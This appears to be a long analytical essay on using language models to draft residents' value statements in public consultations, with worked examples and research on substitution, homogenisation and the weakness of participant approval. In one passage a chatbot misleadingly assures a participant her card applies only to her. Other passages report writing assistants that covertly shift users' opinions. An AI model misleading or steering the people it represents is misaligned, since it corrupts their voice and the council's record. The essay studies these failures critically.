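People who saw great benefits in AI were more willing to join when an AI was involved, while those who saw serious risks were less willing. Education did not predict willingness to take part in general, so Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe a new divide that doesn't follow the familiar ones. But they did not set out to test whether an AI deters less educated people more, because their hypotheses about who would be put off concerned attitudes and experience. It might do so indirectly, since people who had used AI more often were slightly less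 reluctant, and office workers may have had more practice with it than van drivers.

The respondents were also judging something they had only read about, and none of the study's twelve tasks was interviewing people or drafting their statements. People who see a model's work can react differently. Astier and colleagues report that 56 per cent of participants in the Habermas Machine study preferred the model's group statements to those of human mediators, without knowing which were which. Most of Jabarian and Henkel's applicants chose the AI interviewer when they had the option. Reluctance may fade once people have tried a system, but a council must first persuade them to try it.

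### Who starts the interview

The earlier figures for the town show how much this matters. The paper form put the share of people who want the old to have company at 49.3 per cent, when the true share was 45 per cent. Suppose the council replaces the form with an interview, and 97 per cent of those who start it end up with an accurate card, whichever group they belong to. The table shows three possibilities.

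| | Fluent who start | Less fluent who start | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people take part | 90% | 50% | 49.3% |
| Half of those who ignored the form join in | 95% | 75% | 46.8% |
| One in ten less fluent participants refuses to use an AI | 90% | 45% | 50.0% |

If the same people take part, the interview does not change the error. If it attracts residents who ignored the form, it removes more than half of the error. But if it deters even a tenth of the less fluent residents who would have filled in the form, the error grows.

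The evidence on assistance is little help in judging which of these is most likely. The participants in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial had signed up with a company to answer questions for money. The complaint records cover only people who complained, and the German survey measured intentions. So the expression gap could be shrinking among people who are already talking to a chatbot while staying the same or widening across the town. To find out, a council could randomly send half its residents the form and the other half an invitation to the interview. It would have to ask a sample of each half, including people who did not reply, about their schooling and values, and count everyone it had contacted in the denominator.

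## How a model's wording can replace the participant's

The comparison between the paper form and the interview assumed that everyone who finished the interview got an accurate card. But a model that drafts people's statements will get some wrong, and may make more mistakes with some people than with others.

### Same meaning, changed meaning, adopted meaning

Suppose Peter tells the chatbot "her next door, sat in that kitchen every night", and the model drafts a card saying that older neighbours should have company in the evenings. Like a good interpreter, the model has replaced nearly all of Peter's words but kept what he cares about, so he loses only his own way of putting it.

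Now suppose the model drafts a card saying that older people should be able to live independently. That is a reasonable guess from the same sentence, but it isn't why Peter minds. The difference would matter if the council offered grocery deliveries in place of the bus. Deliveries would help the woman next door stay in her home, but she would still sit in the kitchen every night. This is substitution, where an assisted statement says something the participant did not mean or leaves out something they did. Omissions can do as much damage as additions. If the card said only that residents should have company, the council could honour it by opening a youth club, which would not help the woman next door.

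Peter might also read the card about independence, remember how his mother hated asking for lifts, and decide that independence matters to him too. The card was wrong when the model drafted it but right by the time he approved it. On the recording view this is still an error, but on the forming view the card may be faithful, provided he had not already made up his mind.

If the model changes a participant's meaning and the participant never adopts the new one, that is an error on either view. But the council can't recognise the error from the card alone, because in all these cases the card is fluent and Peter has approved it.

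### "Only with fellow Christians"

Klingefjord and colleagues print in full the interview with the woman who began by calling abortion murder. It ends in a disagreement about the card. She is a Christian, and in her first message she told the girl in the question not to have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and the baby feels pain and has a soul. Later she remembered how scared she had been when she thought she was pregnant herself, wrote that she now thinks about how others would feel, and added that the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance.

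The chatbot then presented a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT "should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs". ChatGPT was to attend to situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions, actions that align with the beliefs, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", and the consequences of not adhering to the beliefs.

She replied "Yes exactly", but said this applied only if the user was a Christian. She explained that her Bible teaches that other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own faith. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. It added that ChatGPT would respect other users' beliefs too. She refused, because this was what she objected to. The chatbot then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only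 with fellow Christians", she wrote. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

The card keeps her belief that faith should guide a decision like this one. It leaves out the baby, the main subject of her first message, and her advice not to have the abortion. It also leaves out her fear and her concern for other people's feelings, although she mentioned both when the chatbot asked what she attends to. It adds loyalty and blessing, which she never mentioned. Most importantly, it also covers users of every religion. If a woman whose church permits abortion asked ChatGPT for advice, the card would have ChatGPT support her in a decision that the participant calls murder.

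The card can be defended. The girl in the question is a Christian, so the card satisfies the participant's condition in her case. The designers wanted to collect the concern behind each verdict on abortion rather than the verdict itself. They also wanted it in a form that people on both sides could share, and a Muslim or an atheist can see the point of helping believers to live by their faith. The participant may also benefit from a rule that protects every religion, because it would stop ChatGPT from arguing her out of her own. Klingefjord and colleagues consider the card "a substantial reduction in ideology" compared with the participant's first message.

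This explains why a designer might want the card, but it doesn't justify crediting the card to her, since she had explicitly rejected the version that covers every religion. Her condition would also have been easy to record. The moral graph attaches a context to each comparison between values, such as "When advising someone in distress", and "when advising a Christian" could have been another. The card also appears to leave out a value along with what the designers call ideology. The sacredness of life seems to fit Taylor's definition of a value at least as well as religious adherence does, because she wants to honour it for its own sake.

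The chatbot's assurance that the card was specific to her was misleading, because the trial was meant to collect values for training a chatbot that talks to everyone. Her value became part of a branch of the moral graph about religion. The winning card in that branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", is even further from the view that there is only one way to God, because it would have ChatGPT consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

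One interview can't show how often this happens, and this one was a hard case. The designers picked it because a model had rated its opening message the most ideological of all the answers about abortion. But they present the result as a success, so they probably wouldn't have counted it as an error.

### A card drafted for somebody else

Because the system merges matching cards, Peter may also receive a card that the model drafted for another person. His words have then changed twice, once when the model paraphrased them and again when the system replaced the paraphrase with a card from someone else's interview. He can judge the final card but can't see how the draft differed. The card in the printed transcript may have come from someone else, which would explain the loyalty and the blessing.

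Suppose Joan is interviewed first, and her card lists older people without cars, hospital visits and evenings alone. Peter's draft lists neighbours who sit by themselves and a driver who waits for people with walking sticks. If the model classifies the two cards as the same value, Peter will see Joan's. He recognises most of it and accepts. The council then never learns about the driver, and Peter appears to have a view on hospital visits. If Peter had gone first, Joan might have received his card. Early participants therefore supply the wording for later ones. If fluent people tend to reply first, the others will more often be given someone else's words.

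Most participants in the trial probably received a card that came from someone else's interview. If about 485 people reached a card, and each of the 85 values in the final graph started with one of them, the other 400 or so received an existing card. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion, and about 13 of these interviews led to the same card, "Informed Autonomy". These participants may have shared a value, or the model may have missed how their values differed.

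Some merging is necessary because a council can't act on 2,000 separate cards. The test for a match is also strict as written. Survey coders sort answers into much cruder categories and rarely ask respondents whether the category fits, but they don't present it to respondents as something the respondents said. An organiser could reduce the risk by showing participants the draft and the match side by side, and by keeping the draft whichever they chose.

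### Essays that lose their conclusions

Studies of writing with a model give some idea of how often meanings change. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were randomly given access to a language model to use however they liked. In this group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves, and the other 27 had the model generate much of it. Another model classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the 27 heavy users than among the 45 people without access.

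The researchers randomised access to the model, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness have more reason to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. With only 27 heavy users, a few essays could also change the figure considerably. However, heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

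A second study avoids self-selection by comparing human and machine edits of the same texts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to three models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. To measure how far each revision moved from its draft, they used embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, with similar meanings close together. The students' revisions moved short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction.

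Embeddings also change with vocabulary, so a large movement doesn't prove that an essay's meaning changed. The examples are clearer evidence. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

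The researchers don't count how many conclusions changed in this way. The expert's comments also dealt with content, which may have encouraged the models to go beyond grammar, although the emotional language changed even more when the comments were left out. All three models were small and fast, and better ones may follow such instructions more closely. Still, the study gives organisers reason to doubt that light editing is safe. Even when the models made minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. Removing "I" and "her" from a resident's comment may also remove the neighbour it was about.

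Models may also change which considerations people appear to care about. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference, each with one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a model. People commented more on clarity and relevance, while the reviews attributed to models had more comments on reproducibility. A review shows what its writer attends to when judging a paper, much as a values card does for other choices. But the conference had banned AI-written reviews, so the reviewers who used a model anyway may have had different priorities from the rest.

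### Opinions that follow the suggestions

Writing with a model can also change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured social media, one that was critical of it, or neither. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, while those with neither assistant were about evenly balanced. The assistant seems to have added to participants' arguments without replacing them, because their posts still began more positively and became more critical, as the control group's did.

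Two larger experiments followed in 2026, with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the position of an assistant that offered biased suggestions as they typed. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Similar suggestions shown as fixed text influenced people less than the assistant did.

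The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose, and they surveyed people straight after the task, so the new opinions may not have lasted. An interviewing chatbot with no such instructions would presumably have a weaker influence. But the results are still relevant to the case where Peter adopts the model's meaning. On the forming view, a card can be faithful only if he is free to refuse it, and people can't easily refuse an influence they haven't noticed. Organisers who want to help people form values therefore need to do more than ask participants whether they felt pressed. They could randomly give each participant one of two equally plausible drafts, then ask weeks later which of the two values they would rather live by. If most still chose the one they had been given, the draft had probably shaped their view.

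### A drift towards the model's usual style and values

There is evidence that a model's changes to people's statements tend to run in particular directions, which makes them less likely to cancel out in a total than changes that vary from person to person. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

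The average similarity between the Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The suggestions shifted the Indians' writing towards the Americans' unassisted writing more than they shifted the Americans' writing towards the Indians'. A program trained to tell the two nationalities apart by their emails was right about 83 per cent of those written without suggestions and 60 per cent of those written with them. Corrected grammar doesn't explain this, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce the number of errors in the Indians' essays.

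Some content also disappeared when participants had suggestions. One Indian participant, writing about the festival of Diwali without help, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps but wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Both descriptions are accurate, but the second would fit many other festivals. No Indian participant chose sushi as a favourite food without suggestions, but it was the favourite in three of the essays written with them. Sushi was one of the model's usual first suggestions. The numbers are small and come from different people, so they are only a hint that the model changed what people claimed to like.

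On average, 53 per cent of the text in the Indians' essays came from the model, compared with 42 per cent in the Americans'. People who find writing harder are the ones assistance is meant to help, but they may lose more of what they meant if they lean more on a model. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 National Literacy Trust survey in which young people who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to what an AI produced, while those who struggled were more likely to use its text wholesale.

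Models also draw on a narrow range of values. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, such as whether to pay for a brother's graduate school. They compared the reasons that Reddit users and language models gave for their judgements, sorting these into 60 values. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for the users' top ten. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models were mostly repeating values that users also mentioned often. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the users'.

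The models in this study gave their own judgements, whereas a model that drafts somebody else's card works from that person's answers. But if a participant says little, the model has to fill the gap, and may do so with a value it mentions often. Care, well-being and compassion together made up 30.2 per cent of the models' mentions and 10.6 per cent of the users'. People raised convenience and prosperity, among other values, more than models did. A resident who just wants a convenient bus might therefore get a card about caring for the vulnerable.

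Organisers can reduce this tendency. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with a sample of the values that people raise on a given topic, the match with people's values improved by 64.3 per cent. This helps a model imitate a crowd, but it doesn't show which of those values Peter holds.

### Minority views in summaries

Even an accurate card can lose its meaning when a model summarises it with hundreds of others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 written opinions each and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored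 lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

Unusual opinions also scored lower when software identified them by their content, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 or 0.002, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The people the software identified were mostly not the ones who felt they were in the minority. Those who felt that way often held quite common views but expressed them with less confidence or clarity, which the researchers suggest made their statements easier to overlook. One participant, for example, was unsure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data.

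If that explanation is right, the summaries have an articulacy bias, since people with common views are given less weight because of how they express them. But the study doesn't compare clear and unclear versions of the same opinion. The scoring model's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and the model may be worse at recognising a hesitant opinion in a summary. To separate these explanations, researchers could rewrite half of the hesitant opinions in a confident style without changing their content, and have people score the resulting summaries.

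Other systems represent minority opinions better. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers when it drafted its first group statements. After members wrote their criticisms, it gave the minority more weight than its numbers alone would give it. Its simulated election has to take every member into account. The groups were also small, and a single minority opinion is much harder to overlook among five people than among a thousand.

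### When assistance makes the count worse

The town's figures show how much substitution is tolerable in a consultation. In the town, 45 per cent of residents actually hold value A, that old people should have company. Consultation by paper form recorded 49.3 per cent, or 51.0 per cent if officials also gave fluent statements extra weight. Suppose a model now interviews all 2,000 residents and the council gives every card equal weight, which removes the expression and uptake gaps.

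Among the 1,000 less fluent residents, 700 hold value B, that the council should not waste money. Suppose that a share d of these 700 end up with a card that reads as A. One of them might say "it goes past empty, just the driver sat there on his own", and the model might take this as a remark about loneliness. The recorded share of A is then

(900 + 700d) / 2,000 = 45% + 35d percentage points

If d is 0.2, the model has misread 140 people, and the recorded share is 52 per cent. The result becomes less accurate than the unassisted 51.0 per cent once d is above about 0.17. If officials had given all the forms equal weight, the interview would be less accurate than the form once d passed about 0.12. If the same 140 people had stayed silent, the recorded share would have been only 48.4 per cent. Misreading raises the share more than silence does because each misread card takes a statement from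 B and also adds one to A.

The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the model also turns the same share of the less fluent A-holders' cards into B. There are only 300 of these people, so the errors only partly cancel, and the recorded share is 45% + 20d points.

| Share of cards misread | Only B read as A | Both values misread equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.8% | 46.0% |
| 10% | 48.5% | 47.0% |
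| 20% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| 30% | 55.5% | 51.0% |

No study has measured d for a values interview. The work on models' values suggests that errors from B to A would be more common than the reverse, because models mention care so often. However, a 20 per cent error rate may be far too high for a patient interviewer. A council could estimate the error rate by taking a sample of participants and asking people who know them well to read the full interviews and say which value each one expresses. It would need to do this separately for fluent and less fluent residents, because a low average could hide a high rate among people like Peter.

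### People who write for others

Defenders of assisted articulation can point out that human scribes also change what people say. In *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022) compared 15 witness statements, written by police officers in England and Wales and signed by the witnesses, with recordings of the interviews. All 15 statements contained errors, and 13 included details that the witness had never mentioned, such as brown hair or an unobstructed view. One witness spoke of a "few of the lads", and the officer wrote "gang of youths". Another couldn't hear what people were saying, but the officer wrote that the witness recalled the conversation.

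The sample is small and consists mostly of thefts, and an officer thinking about a trial has more reason than a council's interviewer to tidy up a story. But the officers had difficulties that would be familiar to any interviewer. They had to listen, think of the next question and take notes at the same time, and they may have had an idea of what a good statement looks like. It would therefore be unfair to reject a model for mistakes that human interviewers also make. A model also has one clear advantage, since a typed interview leaves a complete record that anyone can check the card against. Police interviews often leave no recording, and Milne and colleagues recommend filming them.

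The comparison is less favourable to the model when one system interviews a whole town. Thirty human interviewers would have different habits, and one might hear loneliness everywhere while another hears complaints about tax. A single model would bring the same habit to every interview, which is closer to the table's column of errors in one direction. Human interviewers can share a bias too, especially if they share training or social class. To find out which is worse, a council could have people and a model draft statements from the same recorded interviews, then compare how often each set was wrong and whether its errors favoured the same value.

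People who rely on a model may also lose practice in speaking for themselves. Peter may get a good card from every consultation and still have nothing to say at a public meeting, where no chatbot can help him. Fraser argued that members of subordinate groups find their own words by talking among themselves, and private interviews with a machine could replace those conversations. If the council came to expect polished cards, it might also become less patient with residents who write their own comments.

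But Peter was getting little practice from a form on which he wrote four words. An interview at least makes him answer questions about what he noticed and why he minded, and he may remember the answers when a neighbour asks him about the bus. The loss of practice may not be a serious objection for someone whose disability makes speech or writing permanently difficult. For Peter, an interview probably gives more practice if the chatbot keeps asking until he has said what he means himself than if it offers a finished card after two replies. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning residents to the form or to one of these two kinds of interview, and asking them all some months later to explain their view on a different issue without help.

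## What a participant's approval of the text shows

Designers of assisted articulation usually answer worries about substitution by pointing out that participants read and approve the text. If Peter approved a card about company in the evenings, a critic who has never met him seems badly placed to insist that he meant something else.

### How participants rated the results

In the Moral Graph Elicitation trial, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues asked them, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" and counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. When asked about the cards that remained after merging, 95 per cent of participants felt that theirs represented them well. The ratings were better than those from two Polis consultations of 300 people each, which the designers ran for comparison. People whose first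 message sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

However, the question covers two things at once, so someone who disliked their own card but was pleased with the values they had voted for could reasonably answer 4. The paper also describes another rating, of 89 per cent, in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of participants who thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the moral graph. In an appendix, it is the share of cases in which people endorsed a winning value ahead of their own. These descriptions are not equivalent, because a person can accept that a vote was fair and still prefer the value that lost.

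Opinions were more divided in a smaller study. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026), in *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, tested ChatGPT as an assistant in an online dialogue about protecting humanity from the risks of AI. Participants proposed and explained actions, and ChatGPT rewrote each explanation to make it more specific, measurable and relevant, and to make clear who should act. Twelve of the 18 participants rated the rewrites. Five said ChatGPT had improved their text somewhat or not at all, five said "a lot", and two gave higher ratings. Seven found it helpful for organisers to run everyone's ideas through the model and return them for correction and approval, while the other five preferred to use the model themselves. The questionnaire offered no option for doing without the model, although about a third of the participants remained sceptical.

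These participants were specialists in fields such as AI development, ethics and cyber security, so they were well equipped to find fault with a draft. They needed that skill, because several drafts left out their original text and they had to put it back. In the questionnaire, they also judged whether the text had improved, not whether it still said what they meant. A text can improve without keeping its meaning, for example when a draft turns a vague complaint into an excellent proposal for something else.

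A participant's answer depends heavily on what they are asked. In the essay trial described earlier, an organiser who asked only about satisfaction would not have learned that heavy users of the model found their essays less creative and less in their own voice.

### From approval to fidelity

The argument from approval to fidelity needs several premises:

1. Participants know what they value well enough to recognise a wrong description of it.
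2. They read the draft closely enough to notice an error.
3. The draft is specific enough to be wrong about someone.
4. Participants object when they notice an error.
5. They approved the draft.
6. So the draft probably expresses what they value.

When a waiter reads back an order, the customer's approval is good evidence that it is right. She knows what she asked for, the list is short, and she will complain if the waiter has written down the wrong dish. Approval is weaker evidence for longer texts about less definite things. Witnesses had signed all of the faulty police statements that Milne and colleagues examined.

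### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether people notice when someone else changes their answers. They recruited 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

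A slip of paper on the first page hid a second set of statements. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and came off, leaving their marks beside statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers asked them to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

Participants noticed 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed controversies, counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53 per cent had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. These people were not indifferent to the questions. The reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the scale, and 31 per cent of reversals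 went unnoticed even where the original answer was a 1 or a 9. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment, during a Swedish election campaign, in which voters detected no more than 22 per cent of altered replies.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. It clearly undermines the second premise, but its effect on the first is less certain. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that people who miss a reversal have no real attitude, because then half of Swedes would have had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. People also have good reason to trust an answer marked in their own pencil.

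A participant reading a values card is probably more alert than the people in the park, because the chatbot asks whether the card is accurate and invites changes. But the error may be harder to spot, because the card about independence gives a different reason for the same objection rather than the opposite of what Peter meant.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a later study in Argentina, people were less confident about altered replies even when they had not noticed the alteration, and the alterations did not change how they intended to vote. An organiser could therefore ask participants how sure they are about a card and recheck the approvals they are unsure about. This may not always work, because Hall and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with jam and tea in which undetected swaps did not change participants' confidence.

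Approving a text can also change what a person thinks. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers showed 54 volunteers a film of a kidnapping, secretly altered their answers to a questionnaire about it, and discussed the altered answers with them. When volunteers had accepted an alteration, their later answers moved towards it in 68 per cent of cases. These were memories of a film, but *Depolarizing American voters* reports a similar effect on political attitudes. False feedback about their survey answers made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to both candidates, at least for the moment. If Peter explains to the chatbot why independence matters to him, he may believe it more by the end of the conversation. His approval in a survey five minutes later would then be sincere, but the council would learn little from it about why he objected to the cut.

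Writers also made far fewer and smaller edits than expected in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), where researchers asked them to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The researchers therefore stopped analysing the size of the edits and recorded only whether a writer had made any. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes. But according to the paper's title, the assistance distorted how others perceived the writers' opinions, so a lack of edits is poor evidence that readers will understand what the writer thinks.

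### Descriptions that fit nearly everyone

Participants may also approve a card because it would suit almost anybody. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality sketches. All the sketches were identical, and the students rated their accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* reports a replication in which psychology undergraduates rated such a description above 80 out of 100. The effect also occurs when the description seems to come from a computer. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants answered dummy questions and received identical reports from a fictitious algorithm, which they rated at 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 9.

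According to *Psychological Characteristics of Children of Alcoholics*, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1956 that people accept such descriptions because they are too vague, two-sided, flattering or widely true to reject, which also makes them useless for telling people apart. *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* adds that people accept a description more readily if it is positive, seems scientific and follows a professional procedure. A values card can easily meet all three conditions, because it describes something admirable about the participant and comes from an advanced computer system after fifteen minutes of personal questions.

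The card's list of things to attend to can make it quite specific. For example, a card that mentions neighbours who cannot drive would not suit everyone. But a card that says ChatGPT should "help people find their own way" would suit Joan, Peter and most of the people who want to cut the bus.

For this reason, the 95 per cent acceptance rate for merged cards is hard to interpret. The system may have been good at finding people who shared a value, or most participants might have accepted most cards. To help decide between these explanations, the organiser could also show each participant a card that the system scored as a poor match and ask the same question about it. The 95 per cent would be impressive if only 30 per cent felt well represented by the poorly matched card, but it would mean very little if 90 per cent did.

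### Saying yes

Some people say yes to almost any statement, which survey researchers call yea-saying or acquiescence. If less articulate participants did this more than others, their approval would be least informative where errors matter most. Much of the older research suggests that they do. *Clusters of cultures* reports that yea-saying is more common among older and less educated people, and more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* also reports that it is more common among older, poorer and less educated Americans.

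Newer evidence has made the link with education less certain. In 2023, Hill and Roberts published experiments in which some respondents read a claim about politics and others read its denial. They found plenty of yea-saying, and more of it among the less educated. But they had not noticed that the survey company had entered the education level of 14 respondents as −3105. In their correction, *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2025) report that removing those values reversed the result, so that more educated respondents appeared more prone to yea-saying.

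*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias: A Cautionary Tale* explains the reversal by repeating the experiment on the original survey platform and on a panel with better respondents. On the original platform, people who claimed to have postgraduate degrees were again the most likely to agree with whatever they read. On the better panel, yea-saying was less than half as common and was unrelated to education. The paper attributes the original pattern to careless and fraudulent respondents. The council therefore can't assume that residents who left school early will approve anything, or that graduates won't.

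Those experiments asked about items in the news, and it may be harder to contradict a chatbot that has just thanked you for sharing a personal story. The participant in the interview about abortion did contradict it, but a more accommodating person would have stopped at "Yes exactly". The chatbot could make it easier to object by asking what is wrong with the card, or by offering two drafts and letting the participant reject both.

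### What an approval rate leaves unknown

Let f be the share of texts that are faithful, and c the chance that a participant approves an unfaithful one. If participants approve every faithful text, then

approval = f + (1 − f)c

Suppose two towns' councils use different chatbots, and residents in both towns approve every faithful card. In the first town, 85 per cent of cards are faithful and residents approve 30 per cent of the unfaithful ones, so overall approval is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3, or 89.5 per cent. In the second, 65 per cent of cards are faithful and residents approve 70 per cent of the unfaithful ones, so overall approval is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.7, also 89.5 per cent. About 5 per cent of the approved cards are wrong in the first town and 27 per cent in the second, but neither council can tell from the ratings which of these error rates it has.

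If c were known, rearranging the formula would give f = (approval − c)/(1 − c). The table shows the results for the 89.1 per cent from the Moral Graph Elicitation trial, assuming that figure measures approval of the cards.

| Chance of approving an unfaithful card | Share of cards that are faithful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 70% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 45.5% |

The people in the Swedish park accepted about half of the reversals. If participants were as likely to approve a wrong card as the people in the park were to accept a reversal, more than a fifth of the cards in the trial would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the two groups were doing different tasks.

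An organiser could estimate c by planting errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did something similar with 50 people comparing pairs of texts. On some trials, it showed participants the text they had rejected and presented it as the one they had chosen. A council could change one important line on each card in a small random sample, count how many residents approved the altered cards, and then explain the change and restore the line. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, which grew out of the conversation. The council would also have to make sure that residents didn't go home believing the altered version, as some of the volunteers who watched the kidnapping film might have done.

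The same uncertainty can hide articulacy bias. Suppose residents approve every faithful card. If 90 per cent of fluent residents' cards are faithful and these residents approve 30 per cent of the rest, their approval rate is 93 per cent. If only 70 per cent of less fluent residents' cards are faithful but they approve 77 per cent of the rest, their rate is also 93 per cent. The council would see equal approval rates, although the model had misdescribed three times as large a share of the less fluent residents.

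### Picking one's own card

In a harder test, the participant has to find their own card among several similar ones. Before Peter has seen his card, the organiser could mix it with three others that the model drafted for people who also opposed the cut. The organiser would then ask Peter which card fits him best. Someone who would say yes to any of the four has only a one in four chance of choosing their own.

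Suppose a share s of participants recognise their card and the others guess. With k cards, the share who pick correctly is p = s + (1 − s)/k, so

s = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

If 70 per cent choose correctly from four cards, s is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60 per cent. The equation for p has the same form as the one for approval, with 1/k in place of c. The advantage is that the organiser sets k and so knows the chance of a lucky guess, whereas c depends on how careful, polite or tired the participants are.

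The organiser should choose the other cards carefully. If they concern parking and council tax, Peter will pick out his own card even if it is badly wrong. If two of them express his value just as well, he may pick one of those, and a good card will be counted as a failure. He might also recognise a detail instead of the value. For example, his card might say that older people should live independently, but he could pick it out because it is the only one that mentions a kitchen. The organiser should therefore remove such details from all four cards and allow the answer "none of these".

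This test can't show whether the interview helped to form Peter's value. He might choose the card about independence because the chatbot's questions had persuaded him that independence matters. He would pass, and the card might be faithful to what he values now, but the result would not show what he valued before the interview. Running the test again a month later would show whether the value had lasted, but not whether it came from the interview.

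### Predicting what people will say next

A faithful card should also help someone else predict what the participant thinks about a new case. The council could hold back a few proposals, such as the grocery deliveries, and ask Peter about them separately. People who had read only his card would then guess his answers, and the card about independence would probably lead them to guess wrong about the deliveries.

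In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month, writing an average of about 159 messages each. A model used the chats to predict their answers to a standard questionnaire, which measures 19 values with three questions each. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but the model overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. After a two-hour session in which they examined what the AI had inferred about them, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

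A participant can therefore be convinced by an account that is only moderately accurate and wrong in a consistent direction. Models show the same bias when judging everyday dilemmas, where they mention autonomy far more often than people do. The participants did use some judgement, however, and objected when the AI made too much of a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or relied on a stereotype.

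Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how well particular decisions can be predicted. An AI interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions about different aspects of their psychology, followed up on their answers and wrote a summary of each person. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which values or obligations conflict, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their answers.

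| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The summary only | 38.8% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

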